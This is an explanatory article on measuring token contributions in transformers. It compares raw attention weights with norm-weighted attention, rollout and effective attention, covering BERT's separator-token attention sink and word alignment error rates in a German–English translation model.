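# Norm-based and value-weighted measures of token contributions in transformers

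## What an attention layer adds up, and what counts as a contribution

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, processes a sequence, usually text, by repeatedly mixing information between positions. It does this through attention. For each position, the network computes attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, and uses them to average vectors from the sequence. How much a word adds depends on both its weight and the vector that the weight multiplies, and how much of that addition remains in the output depends on the rest of the layer. Researchers have often read heat maps of attention weights, which are easy to extract and draw, as showing which words a model relied on. Norm-based and value-weighted measures are meant to capture the factors that the weights leave out.

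### From attention weights to a sum of vectors

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a learned vector for each. In the transformer that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation, this vector has 512 entries and includes a code for the token's position.

An attention head is a unit with four learned matrices. To update position i, it multiplies the vector x_i by a matrix W_Q to get a query. It also multiplies every vector x_j in the sequence by W_K to get a key and by W_V to get a value. The dot product of query i with key j, divided by the square root of the key's dimension, gives a score for the pair. A function called softmax then converts the scores for position i into positive numbers that sum to 1, and these are the attention weights α_ij. Finally the head averages the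 values with these weights and multiplies the result by the output matrix W_O, which takes it from the head's own narrow space (64 entries in the original model) back to the full 512. Written out, the head's output is

y_i = ( Σ_j α_ij (x_j W_V + b_V) ) W_O

where b_V is a learned constant, the bias. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so W_O can move inside the sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made this move and obtained

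y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), with f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O.

The rewriting is exact. The transformed value vector f(x_j) depends only on the input at position j, while the weight α_ij depends on the pair, and the query and key matrices affect the output only through this weight. A token with a large weight can therefore add little to the output. Suppose a position gives weight 0.8 to a comma whose transformed value vector has length 0.1, and weight 0.2 to a noun whose transformed value vector has length 2. The comma adds a vector of length 0.08 and the noun adds one of length 0.40, so the noun's contribution is five times as long even though the comma has four times the weight. Norm-weighted attention uses this length, ‖α f(x)‖, in place of α.

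A layer runs several heads side by side, eight in the original model. Vaswani and colleagues describe the heads' results as joined end to end and then multiplied by one large output matrix. Cutting that matrix into one slice per head gives the same result as a plain sum:

Attn(x_i) = Σ_h Σ_j α_ij^h f_h(x_j)

Here h runs over the heads. Since the order of summation does not matter, we can group all the terms for token j, and their sum is what the whole attention block adds from position j. Two heads may add vectors that point in opposite directions and partly cancel. The average of the heads' attention weights, shown in many heat maps, cannot reveal this.

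### The rest of the layer

In the original design, a layer does the following to each position.

1. The attention block computes the sum above.
2. A residual connection adds the position's old vector x_i to that sum, unchanged.
3. Layer normalization rescales the result y. It subtracts the mean m(y) of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation s(y), multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant: LN(y) = (y − m(y)) / s(y) ⊙ γ + β.
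4. The feed-forward block processes the position on its own, with no access to the others: FFN(x) = max(0, xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2. A second residual connection and a second normalization follow.

These steps differ in how well they preserve a sum with one part per token. The residual connection preserves it and adds one more term. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, showed that layer normalization also splits exactly for a given input, even though s(y) depends on all the parts together. Each part is centered, divided by the s(y) of the whole vector and multiplied by γ, which leaves only the constant β belonging to no token.

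The feed-forward block is the main obstacle to tracing token contributions, because its nonlinear function, here max(0, ·), sets negative numbers to zero. If one token contributes 3 and another −2, the sum is 1, which the function leaves unchanged. Processed separately, the two parts would give 3 and 0, which sum to 3. Any method that traces contributions through this block therefore needs a rule for dividing the result among the tokens.

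Newer models keep the same parts but change some details. Most now normalize before each block instead of after it, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and some, such as Llama 2, do not subtract the mean. When normalization comes first, the vector at each position is a running sum, commonly called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as the input vector plus everything the attention and feed-forward blocks have added so far. They also list more recent variants, such as Llama 3's grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values. The attention output is still a weighted sum. Llama 3's gated feed-forward block multiplies two functions of its input, which makes its output even harder to split by token.

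The word "contribution" sometimes refers to everything an attention or feed-forward block adds to the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) uses it this way, and reports that in Llama 3.1 70B these additions shrink sharply, relative to the stream, near the middle of the network. A token's contribution is only the part of a block's addition that comes from that token.

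Which tokens can contribute depends on the type of transformer. In an encoder such as BERT, every position can draw on every other. A decoder produces text from left to right, and a mask sets the attention weights on later positions to zero. The original transformer, built for translation, has both an encoder and a decoder. Its encoder reads the source sentence, and each decoder layer has a second attention block, cross-attention, which takes queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder's output. In that block, the terms α_ij f(x_j) bring in source words, while the residual connection carries the decoder's own vector, which reflects the target prefix (the translation produced so far). GPT-style models have only a decoder and no cross-attention, so the prompt and the generated text form a single sequence.

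### Three questions for any measure

Turning these sums into scores requires three decisions, and most disagreements between methods go back to one of them.

A method may count only attention, or it may also include the residual connection, normalization and the feed-forward block. The choice has large effects because the residual connection carries each position's previous vector forward in full, so a method that includes it attributes more of each position's content to that position itself.

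A contribution metric is a rule for turning a vector into a number. Ferrando and colleagues describe using the vector's length and its distance from the block's output. Another option is projection onto the output, which measures how far the vector extends in the output's direction. A made-up example shows how much these metrics can differ. Three tokens add two-dimensional vectors, and the output is their sum, (2, 0).

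| Token | Vector added | Length | Distance from output | Projection onto output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | (0, 3) | 3 | 3.6 | 0 |
| C | (0, −3) | 3 | 3.6 | 0 |

Token A ranks last by vector length. It accounts for the entire output by distance (where closer means a larger contribution) or by projection, because the long vectors added by B and C cancel each other out.

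The weighted sum describes only one layer. After the first layer, x_j is the vector at position j and already contains information from other tokens, so a method needs a way to join the layers. One solution is a token decomposition, which writes every internal vector as a sum with one part per input token and carries those parts through the layers. Another is to compute a table of token-to-token scores for each layer and multiply the tables.

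### Rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They average the heads' attention weights in each layer into one matrix W, whose row i holds the weights that position i gives to all positions. To represent the residual connection, they mix W equally with the identity matrix I, giving A = 0.5W + 0.5I, and then multiply the A matrices of successive layers. Each entry of A is treated as the proportion of information that passes along one connection. A path's share is the product of the proportions along its connections, and a token's score is the sum of the shares of all paths that lead from it.

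In an example with two tokens and two layers, position 1 in the first layer gives weights (0.8, 0.2) to tokens 1 and 2, and position 2 gives (0.6, 0.4). Averaging these weights with the identity matrix gives A_1 the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7). In the second layer the weights are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8), so the rows of A_2 are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.9). The product A_2 A_1 has the rows (0.72, 0.28) and (0.36, 0.64).

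For position 2 at the top, rollout gives token 1 a score of 0.36, although position 2's raw weight on position 1 in the second layer is 0.2. The score is the sum of two paths. One goes up through position 1 in the first layer and crosses to position 2 in the second, contributing 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The other crosses to position 2 in the first layer and stays there, contributing 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Most of token 1's influence therefore reaches the top through position 2 itself, and the second layer's attention weights do not show this.

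Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an unknown-word symbol and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between these effects and raw attention was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the sixth. The correlation with rollout rose steadily across the layers, from 0.32 to 0.71. This is good evidence that raw weights in upper layers are a poor guide to the influence of input tokens, at least in a small model on a task with one decisive word. The evidence from a larger model is much weaker. On a version of DistilBERT trained for sentiment, neither raw attention nor rollout had a correlation above 0.13 with input gradients (the sensitivity of the output to each token).

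In deep models, rollout tends to give every position nearly the same list of scores. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, analyze it as a product of matrices whose rows each sum to 1, and the rows of such a product tend to grow alike. In the example, the first entries of the two rows differ by 0.6 in both A_1 and A_2, but by only 0.36 in the product. Six layers of this kind would leave a gap of less than 0.05. This convergence need not occur in every network, but Biccari and colleagues found it strengthening with depth in transformers trained to predict a person's age from metabolic data.

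Abnar and Zuidema warn that in decoders, rollout scores pile up on early tokens, which more positions can attend to, unless one first corrects for the mask. They also assume an even split between attention and the residual connection. Rollout over attention weights leaves out the value and output matrices, normalization and the feed-forward block. Rollout has critics, and several later methods keep the multiplication but apply it to matrices of norms or distances.

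### Faithfulness and how to test it

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. They illustrate the danger of a plausible but unfaithful explanation with a judge who sees one alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They argue that human judgment cannot measure faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation was right would not need one. They also regard faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies, and some input will always show a difference between the explanation and the model.

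The usual tests delete words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, define two scores. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full text x, and let r be the tokens that the explanation ranks highest. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

Suppose a classifier gives "a dull and pointless film" a 0.90 probability of being negative, and an explanation ranks "dull" and "pointless" highest. Without those two words the probability drops to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. With only those two words it is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A faithful ranking should score high on comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low on sufficiency. Either score is negative if the model becomes more confident on the shortened text.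 DeYoung and colleagues also average each score over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%, so that the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

The results for movie reviews show why plausibility and faithfulness need separate tests. The classifier had an attention layer on top of BERT and a recurrent network. Its attention weights agreed with human-marked evidence better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). LIME perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the results. It did better on comprehensiveness, scoring 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for a random ranking. However, deleting tokens gives the model texts unlike those it was trained on, which is a weakness of this test.

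By then researchers had already questioned whether raw attention weights show which inputs matter to a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that in recurrent networks the weights correlated only weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could yield the same prediction. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) found that the weights were noisy predictors of importance even for the vectors that enter the attention layer directly. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention counts as explanation depends on how one defines explanation, and that a fair test must train a whole alternative model instead of swapping the weights in a finished one.

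## Norm-weighted attention in BERT and the separator token

BERT is an encoder that Google released in 2018, trained on 3.3 billion tokens of English text to fill in masked words and to judge whether one passage follows another. Each input starts with a classification token (CLS), and each passage ends with a separator token (SEP). Neither token stands for a word, but the separator receives a very large share of BERT's attention, and changing that share hardly affects the model's predictions. The first substantial application of norm-weighted attention was to explain this.

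### A large weight with little effect

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments through BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Each segment held two consecutive paragraphs and up to 128 tokens, two of them separators. A head that spread its attention evenly over 128 tokens would give the two separators about 1/64 of it, but heads in layers 6 to 10 gave them more than half. Heads in earlier layers favored the classification token, and heads in the last layers favored periods and commas.

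Separators give more than 90% of their attention weight to themselves and each other. This is evidence against the explanation that they collect a summary of their passage for other positions to use, since they would then attend widely across the passage. Clark and colleagues also noticed that some heads with a recognizable function attend to the separator when that function does not apply. In the tenth head of layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to the separator works as a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

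To test this, they computed the gradient of BERT's masked-word loss with respect to each attention weight, which measures how much a small change in the weight would change the loss. From layer 5 on, when BERT starts attending heavily to the separator, the gradients for that attention are very small. The weights alone cannot explain this, because a weight of 0.8 on one token ought to matter more than a weight of 0.05 on another.

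### Counting the vector as well as the weight

Kobayashi and colleagues argued that the missing factor is the Euclidean length of the transformed value vector, ‖f(x)‖. Because attention weights are positive, ‖α f(x)‖ equals α‖f(x)‖, so one can check whether the attention weight or the vector's length makes a contribution large or small.

Suppose a head updates one position using three tokens, and its transformed value vectors have two entries.

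| Token | α | f(x) | α f(x) | ‖α f(x)‖ | Share of summed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.80 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) | 0.080 | 14% |
| "cat" | 0.15 | (2, 1) | (0.30, 0.15) | 0.335 | 58% |
| "sat" | 0.05 | (−1, 3) | (−0.05, 0.15) | 0.158 | 28% |

The separator has by far the largest attention weight but contributes the least by norm, about a quarter as much as "cat". The percentages make the comparison easy to read, but they omit the absolute lengths. The head's output here is (0.33, 0.30), a short vector given that the two words have transformed vectors of length 2.2 and 3.2. Kobayashi and colleagues used the lengths themselves, which also show when a head adds little from any token.

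### What the norms showed

They used the same pre-trained model and 992 of the Wikipedia sequences, averaging 122 tokens each. For each of the 144 heads, they recorded α, ‖f(x)‖ and their product, then sorted the tokens into four groups: classification tokens, separators, periods and commas, and all other tokens.

They first checked whether ‖f(x)‖ varies enough to matter, since if all transformed vectors had the same length, norms and weights would rank tokens identically. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged a modest 0.22 across heads, so a typical vector is between 0.78 and 1.22 times the mean length. Two tokens at the ends of that range differ in length by a factor of about 1.6, so the norm changes their order only if their weights differ by less than that factor. But in the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times the length of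 the shortest.

Most of the spread in the transformed vectors' lengths comes from the head's value and output matrices. The input vectors vary less in length (an average coefficient of variation of 0.12), probably because the previous layer ends with a normalization. But in every head that Kobayashi and colleagues sampled, the transformation stretches some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others. The length of the vector a token adds thus depends largely on the direction of its input vector relative to those matrices, so the same separator's vector can be short in one head and long in another.

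Averaged by layer, the attention weights reproduced the peaks that Clark and colleagues had found, but the norm-weighted contributions of classification tokens, separators and punctuation were generally small. The rank correlation between α and ‖f(x)‖ was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for classification tokens, −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Special tokens and punctuation therefore tend to have shorter vectors when their weights are large, while ordinary words show almost no relation. Because these correlations pool all layers and heads, much of the correlation for separators may reflect differences between heads. The heads that give the separator a lot of weight also shrink its vector, and heat maps show this pattern in most heads.

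Separators and punctuation are also among the most common tokens in BERT's training data. Out of roughly 30,000 vocabulary entries, the period ranks 2nd, the comma 3rd, the separator 28th and the classification token 50th. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore tested whether BERT shrinks the vectors of common words in general. They reconstructed the training data to count words, averaged the attention weight α and the norm ‖f(x)‖ over all heads for each token, and compared both with the word's frequency rank, where 1 is the most common. The rank correlation was 0.75 for the norm, so rarer words tend to have longer transformed vectors, but only 0.06 for the weight.

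They concluded that BERT reduces the contribution of common words by adjusting the norm and not the attention weight. The claim about the norm is well supported, since the correlation with the norm is still 0.69 without special tokens, periods and commas. The claim about the weight needs qualifying, because without those tokens the correlation with the weight rises to 0.28, so among ordinary words the rarer ones get somewhat more attention. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) also links word frequency to BERT's attention weights, specifically to the pattern in which most positions attend to the same token.

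### Does the separator switch a head off?

The no-op hypothesis starts from the constraint that attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add must still put its weight somewhere. If it puts the weight on a token whose transformed vector is close to zero, it leaves the attending position's vector nearly unchanged. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026) lists BERT's separator and classification tokens among attention sinks and describes this constraint as a widely discussed explanation for sinks, including the first-token sinks of newer models.

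The arithmetic works in both directions. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the triangle inequality: a sum of vectors cannot be longer than the sum of their lengths. Take a head that gives 0.95 of its weight to a separator with a transformed vector of length 0.1, while no other token's vector is longer than 3. Its output has a length of at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.245. For the converse, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved that if a head gives one token at least 1 − ε of its weight and its output is no longer than δ, that token's vector can be no longer than

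(δ + ε V) / (1 − ε)

where V is the length of the longest vector available. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and V = 3, the limit is about 0.26. A head that concentrates on one token and still adds almost nothing must therefore have a short vector there.

The no-op hypothesis predicts the short vectors found in BERT, but they do not prove it. The hypothesis implies that a head attends to the separator when its usual function does not apply, and an average norm contains no information about when this happens. A short vector might also carry a signal that later layers amplify.

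The small gradients are also not fully independent support. If y = Σ α f(x), the derivative of y with respect to one token's weight is that token's f(x), so a small norm of f(x) by itself tends to make the gradient small. The norms thus explain the result that puzzled Clark and colleagues, but the two findings overlap too much to count as separate pieces of evidence.

Changing a sink's value vectors and measuring the effect gives more direct evidence of what the sink does. Fesser and colleagues studied sinks in vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words, and found two kinds that look alike in attention maps. Some had value vectors less than 0.2 times the usual length. Others had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same content to many positions, which they call broadcasting. Replacing the short vectors with zero barely changed the model's final patch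 representations, while zeroing the broadcasting ones changed them substantially. The norm therefore separated sinks with different functions in these models, but nobody has shown that it does so in BERT.

Removing the *attention* to a short-vector sink was much more disruptive than zeroing its value. The three-token example shows how this can happen. Without the separator, the remaining weights rescale to 0.75 for "cat" and 0.25 for "sat", and the output goes from (0.33, 0.30) to (1.25, 1.50), more than four times as long. The separator adds almost nothing to the output itself, but its weight leaves less for the other two tokens. Many studies of attention leave special tokens out, and *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) warned that this is unjustified if attention to them matters when the model runs.

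For BERT itself, some of the best evidence comes from work on compressing models. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) traces a few internal values, so extreme that rounding them ruins the model, to heads that place nearly all their weight on separators and punctuation with small value vectors. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so training a head to ignore all other tokens pushes its scores further and further apart. Kobayashi and colleagues had suggested building an attention mechanism that can collect almost nothing without relying on the separator. Bondarenko and colleagues built two, one that clips small weights to exactly zero and another that gives each head a gate that can shut off its output. In BERT models trained from scratch, the average largest activation fell from 735 to 21.5 with clipping and 39.2 with gates, and word prediction improved slightly.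 This fits the idea that heads need a way to do nothing, although clipping worked badly in OPT, a small decoder model, for reasons they could not explain.

Studies of search models support the conditional part of the hypothesis. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (2024) found that in early layers of a neural retrieval model, unimportant tokens attend heavily to the separator, while repeated relevant words do not. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the separator's no-op role in BERT models that rank documents, and found signs that the classification token plays a similar role until the later layers. The evidence as a whole makes the no-op reading the most likely explanation for most attention to the separator, but does not establish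 that every head uses the token this way.

### Two other ways to correct the weights

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, had already proposed a different correction, called effective attention. If the rows of a matrix T are a head's transformed value vectors, the head's output is the attention matrix A times T. Each head in BERT has 64 dimensions, so when a sequence has more than 64 tokens, some rows of T must be linear combinations of others, and some changes to the attention weights leave the output unchanged. Effective attention removes the part of A that T maps to zero (its component in the left null space of T).

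The three-token example has this property too, since it has three vectors in two dimensions. Changing the weights in the proportions 70 : −3 : 1 has no effect on the output:

70 × (0.1, 0) − 3 × (2, 1) + 1 × (−1, 3) = (0, 0).

Subtracting the component of (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) that lies in this direction leaves effective weights of about 0.007, 0.184 and 0.039. These give the same output, (0.33, 0.30), but the separator's weight is now close to zero. Effective weights are harder to interpret as shares because they no longer sum to 1, and in other cases some can be negative.

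The separator's peak in BERT's middle layers also disappeared when Brunner and colleagues plotted effective attention. But they found that effective and raw attention are identical for sequences shorter than 64 tokens, because the null space is then empty. A separator in a short sentence would therefore keep its full weight even if its vector had a very small norm. Kobayashi and colleagues consider this dependence on length a drawback that norms do not share. They also object that effective attention reflects only whether a weight cancels out, not how strongly the transformation scales each vector.

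The two methods give different results for the classification token. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, applied effective attention to BERT models fine-tuned on five language tasks. The share of attention maps dominated by vertical stripes, in which most positions attend to the same token, fell from 31.8% to 13.0% on paraphrase detection, but only from 17.6% to 14.6% on movie-review sentiment. Separators and punctuation generally lost weight, but the classification token kept about as much as before, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues had found its contribution to be small. This may be because Kobayashi and colleagues examined BERT before fine-tuning, which makes the classification token's final vector the basis for the answer.

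Kobayashi and colleagues argue that plain gradients ignore the length of the vector, just as raw attention weights do. In the sum y = Σ α f(x), the gradient of y with respect to one f(x) is its coefficient α, which is the raw weight again. Clark and colleagues instead differentiated with respect to the weight, and so obtained the other factor, f(x). The argument is exact for this sum, but a whole transformer is not linear, and Kobayashi and colleagues leave the general case open. In the linear case, multiplying the gradient by the input restores the missing length.

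### What the norm leaves out

A vector's length does not indicate its direction. In the example, "sat" adds a vector twice as long as the separator's, but much of it points away from the head's output, so the two contribute almost equally along the output (0.064 and 0.059). *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that value vectors in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters point in so many directions relative to the output that they can reinforce or cancel each other. Later metrics such as ALTI's address this problem. The BERT results also don't show cancellation between heads, because Kobayashi and colleagues measured lengths in each head before averaging them.

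The measure remains useful when the size of an addition matters. Decoders keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory while they generate text, and *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) uses attention weight times value norm as the standard for deciding which to discard. The paper distinguishes this direct contribution from the exact effect of removing a token, which also depends on how the remaining weights rescale.

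The BERT analysis also covers only the output of attention. It compares tokens' contributions with one another, but not with the vector that the residual connection carries past the attention block. An ordinary word may contribute far more than the separator and still barely change the vector at the position that receives it.

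## Word alignments from a German–English translation model

There is no independent record of how much each token should contribute to a position in BERT, so Kobayashi and colleagues could show that norms and attention weights describe BERT differently, but not which measure is better. Translation models allow a more direct comparison, because people who know both languages can mark which source word corresponds to each translated word. The second half of their 2020 paper tests both measures against such annotations.

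A word alignment is a set of links between the words of a sentence and their counterparts in a translation. The statistical translation systems that preceded neural ones depended on alignments, and two tools from that era, GIZA++ and fast_align, became the standard baselines for newer alignment methods. Alignments are also useful for tasks such as transferring formatting from a document to the right place in its translation.

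Cross-attention gives every target position a weight for every source word. Papers on older recurrent models questioned whether such weights can be read as an alignment. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) argued that attention does not play the role that alignment had in statistical systems, and *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) gave examples, such as the words "will" and "come", where attention differs from the alignment.

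### Alignment error rate

Some links are debatable, so many reference alignments distinguish sure links from possible ones. Let A be the links that a method proposes, S the sure links, and P all links that are at least possible, including the sure ones. The alignment error rate is

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

where the vertical bars count links. It is 0 when a method finds every sure link and proposes nothing outside P. If the annotators marked no possible links, as in *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026), AER equals 1 minus the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall.

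When "Ich habe das Haus gesehen" is translated as "I saw the house", the sure links are I–Ich, saw–gesehen, the–das and house–Haus, and saw–habe is a possible link. A method that picks one German word for each English word might propose I–Ich, saw–habe, the–Haus and house–Haus. Two of these four links are sure and three are at least possible, so AER is 1 − (2 + 3) / (4 + 4), or 37.5%. If the method had left "the" without a link, AER would have been 1 − (2 + 3) / (3 + 4), or 28.6%, so a wrong link raises AER more than a missing one does.

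### Weights against norms

Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer to translate German into English on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, and repeated the training with five random seeds. The encoder and decoder each had six layers, with four heads per layer. The test used human-aligned sentence pairs and forced decoding, in which the decoder receives the human translation word by word, regardless of its own predictions.

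They then linked each target word to the source word with the largest score. For attention weights, the score was the sum of α over a layer's heads. For norms, they added the heads' vectors and then measured the length of the result, ‖Σ_h α^h f_h(x_j)‖, so vectors from different heads could cancel. When the tokenizer split a word, they summed scores over the pieces of a source word and averaged them over the pieces of a target word.

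At every step, the decoder receives one target word (the input word) and predicts the next (the output word). In the paper's example, the source contains "ein Schüler" ("a student"), and the decoder has received "a" and should predict "student". Heads in the earlier layers favor "ein", the source of the input word, and heads in the later layers favor "Schüler", the source of the output word. One can therefore use the same attention weights in two ways. The output-word setting links the top-scoring source word to "student", and the input-word setting links it to "a".

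The table gives the AER of the best layer in percent, averaged over the five seeds. It also includes results from a second experiment with eight heads per layer.

| Model and setting | Attention weights | Norms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 heads, output word | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| 4 heads, input word | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| 8 heads, output word | 49.3 | 43.4 |
| 8 heads, input word | 38.7 | 26.3 |

On the same task, fast_align had an error of 28.4 and GIZA++ had 21.0. Norms had lower errors than weights in every row, and lower errors than fast_align in the input-word setting. But in the four-head model, the choice of target word mattered far more than the choice of measure. Switching from the output word to the input word lowered the error of the weights by 17.9 points, while switching from weights to norms lowered the error by 6.3 points in one setting and 4.8 in the other.

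The eight-head model complicates this a little, because the change of word lowered the error of the attention weights by 10.6 points and using norms lowered it by another 12.4. The error also varied more between seeds for the weights, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, against 1.9 for norms. Steadier results across training runs may be as good a reason to use norms as their lower average error.

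All of these figures are optimistic for both measures, because the best layer can only be found using the human alignments. When Kobayashi and colleagues averaged the error over all six layers of the four-head model, it was above 60 for both weights and norms in both settings.

### Why the input word is easier to align

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, pointed out that in the output-word setting the decoder computes its attention before choosing the next word. If two translations diverge at some step to words that correspond to different source words, the attention weights at that step are still identical. Norms have the same problem, because the transformed value vectors do not depend on the output word either.

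By contrast, the decoder's internal vectors already encode the input word. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, trained small networks to identify target words from these vectors. The networks identified more than 98% of input words at every layer, but no more than 83.5% of output words at any layer.

Chen and colleagues then extracted alignments from attention weights alone in the input-word setting. The AER for German to English, from the first layer to the sixth, was 31.5, 22.7, 20.9, 55.7, 80.5 and 81.5. To choose a layer without human alignments, they trained a second model for the opposite direction and took the pair of layers whose alignments agreed best. This picked the third layer in both models, which was the best one.

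Raw weights from a well-chosen layer reached 20.9, which shows that accurate alignments do not require norms. Kobayashi and colleagues obtained a higher 25.0 with norms, but the two studies trained their models differently, and even GIZA++ scored 18.8 in one and 21.0 in the other. The four-point gap is therefore weak evidence that raw weights produce better alignments than norms.

Much of the early pessimism about attention came from how researchers had read it. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, averaged all the attention in a model with a three-layer decoder, while Ding and colleagues took the final layer. Results for "attention weights" on German to English cover a very wide range:

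| Study | Layer | Target word | AER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenkel and colleagues | average of all | output | 66.5 |
| Ding and colleagues | final | output | 53.4 |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | best | output | 47.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | penultimate | output | 33.3 |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | best | input | 29.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | third | input | 20.9 |

These low baselines made alternatives to attention look better than they were. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, concluded that attention may almost fail to capture alignment in some models and proposed two other methods. One of them, prediction difference, masks each source word in turn and measures how much the prediction changes. When Chen and colleagues ran it on their models, it scored 38.1, worse than the 33.3 they got from attention in the penultimate layer.

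Ding and colleagues used gradients with respect to the source words, averaged over 30 noisy copies of the input, and reached an AER of 36.4. This method depends on the output word, and it beat the 41.4 that norms achieved in the output-word setting. Zenkel and colleagues instead added an attention layer to the model. The layer had no residual connection around it, so it had to predict the next word from source information alone. This gave an AER of 31.5. They then adjusted the layer's weights by gradient descent to make the correct target word more likely, which lowered the AER to 26.6. But the attention of an added layer is weak evidence about how the original model translates.

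### The end-of-sentence token

The source sentence ends with a special token that, like BERT's separator, often has a large attention weight but a short transformed value vector. Kobayashi and colleagues did not count links to this token, and considered it the main reason why norms and weights gave different alignments. When a word's largest weight is on the end token, the weight-based method misses a link it might have found, whereas the largest norm is usually on another word.

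Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, examined these errors with the same kind of model and data. The value vector of the end token had almost zero length in every head they plotted. The token whose vector shrank was not the same in all five training runs, and in one run it was the final period. Links to the end token or the final period made up 60.6% of all alignment errors in the output-word setting and 38.7% in the input-word setting.

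They set the weights on these two tokens to zero before picking the largest. This lowered the AER of the weights from 47.7 to 39.3 for the output word and from 29.8 to 23.5 for the input word, slightly better than the results for norms (41.4 and 25.0). Most of the advantage of norms in this experiment may therefore come from discounting one or two uninformative tokens rather than from ranking the remaining words better. Testing norms with the same two tokens masked would settle this, but neither paper reports such a test.

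### Heads with long vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues also found that heads that add longer vectors tend to align words better in the input-word setting but worse in the output-word setting. Across the 24 decoder heads of one model, the rank correlation between a head's average ‖α f(x)‖ and its AER was −0.44 in the first setting and 0.56 in the second. The layer with the longest vectors had an AER of 25.0 in the input-word setting, as good as the best layer, and 83.0 in the output-word setting. The eight-head model showed the same difference between settings, which they left for future work.

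The difference between the two settings explains part of the reversal. A head that points to the source of "a" usually doesn't point to the source of "student", so a head that aligns well with input words will almost always align badly with output words. Chen and colleagues' results by layer show a similar divide. But it remains unclear why heads that point to the source of a word already written add longer vectors than heads that point to the source of the next word. One might have expected the opposite, since the decoder has to predict the next word. A long vector is evidently not a reliable sign that a head matters for the current prediction.

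### Alignments in current translation models

Large language models translate without cross-attention because the source sentence is part of the prompt. Alignments still appear in their self-attention, but only in some heads. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) found that various models have heads that map source tokens to target tokens.

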